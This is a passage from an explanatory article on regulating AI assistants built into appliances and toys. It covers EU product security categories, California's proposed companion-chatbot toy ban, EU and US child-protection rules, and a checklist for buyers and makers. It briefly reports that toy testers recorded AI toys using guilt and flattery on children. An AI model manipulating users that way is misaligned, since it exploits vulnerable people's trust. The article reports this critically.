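The act lists general-purpose home assistants as "important" products, along with smart locks and talking toys, and these face a stricter check before sale. But the category depends on a product's core function, so building an assistant into something else doesn't by itself move that product onto the list. A smart speaker would get the stricter check, while a refrigerator with the same assistant could get the ordinary one, which for most products is the maker's own assessment. Under least privilege, the refrigerator should get the stricter check, or at least an equal one, because it has less reason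 to contain an assistant. The maker must still take care that a bought-in assistant doesn't weaken the refrigerator's security.

These four rules cover whether a function is secure and whether its data and interfaces are necessary for the product's purpose, but not whether the appliance needs the function at all. The maker decides what the purpose is. A refrigerator that reads someone's sleep summary breaks the European rule on data if its purpose is to keep food cold, but the reading may be acceptable if its purpose is to be the family's information centre. A regulator could do a lot by requiring makers to state the basic job separately from the extras, and to let owners switch off everything that only the extras need.

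### Rules for talking toys

Lawmakers have been more willing to question conversation itself when the product is a toy. As introduced in January 2026, California's Senate Bill 867 would ban the sale of toys with companion chatbots for four years to give regulators time to write safety rules. Such a ban addresses whether the function belongs in the product, and rules it out for the whole category. If the definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough, the ban would also cover a well-designed toy that uses a carefully limited model to tell stories from a fixed library.

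From August 2030, the EU's new toy safety regulation will require makers to assess the hazards of each toy, including risks to children's mental health from digital toys. That covers the guilt and flattery that toy testers recorded, which a security rule can't address. But 2030 is a long way off for a product that changes every year, and makers will assess their own toys.

US federal rules on children's online privacy already forbid companies from making a child disclose more personal information than an activity reasonably requires. Amendments in 2025 also banned keeping such information indefinitely. Both rules would make a leak like Bondu's less serious, but neither limits what the toy may say.

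### A checklist for buyers and makers

Most of these checks take a buyer a few minutes, and the best time to do them is while the shop will still take the product back.

| Check | Buyer | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| It works offline | Turn off the router and try everything the device is for | Provide a knob, button or local command for every basic function |
| The assistant can be removed | Turn it off, then see whether the microphone, memory and linked accounts are off too | Offer one setting that removes the assistant with all its permissions and restores the earlier settings |
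| Updates can be declined without losing security fixes | Look for separate settings for security and features; if there is only one, expect features nobody in the house asked for | Send security fixes separately, and ask before adding any permission, including one on the cloud side |
| The end date is stated | Find a month and year, compare it with how long the device should last, and disregard "lifetime" | Print the date on the box, with a second date for the cloud service if it differs |
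| Changes of model are announced | Check the permission list again after each one | Rerun the fixed set of requests first, and publish the results |

If a large appliance fails the end-date check but works offline, the simplest option is to leave it unconnected. Consumer Reports recommends this for anyone who doesn't really want the connected features, and suggests a separate Wi-Fi network for anyone who does. In its 2022 survey, a fifth of Americans owned a smart appliance, but only 7% owned a large one and used its smart features, so few people would miss much.
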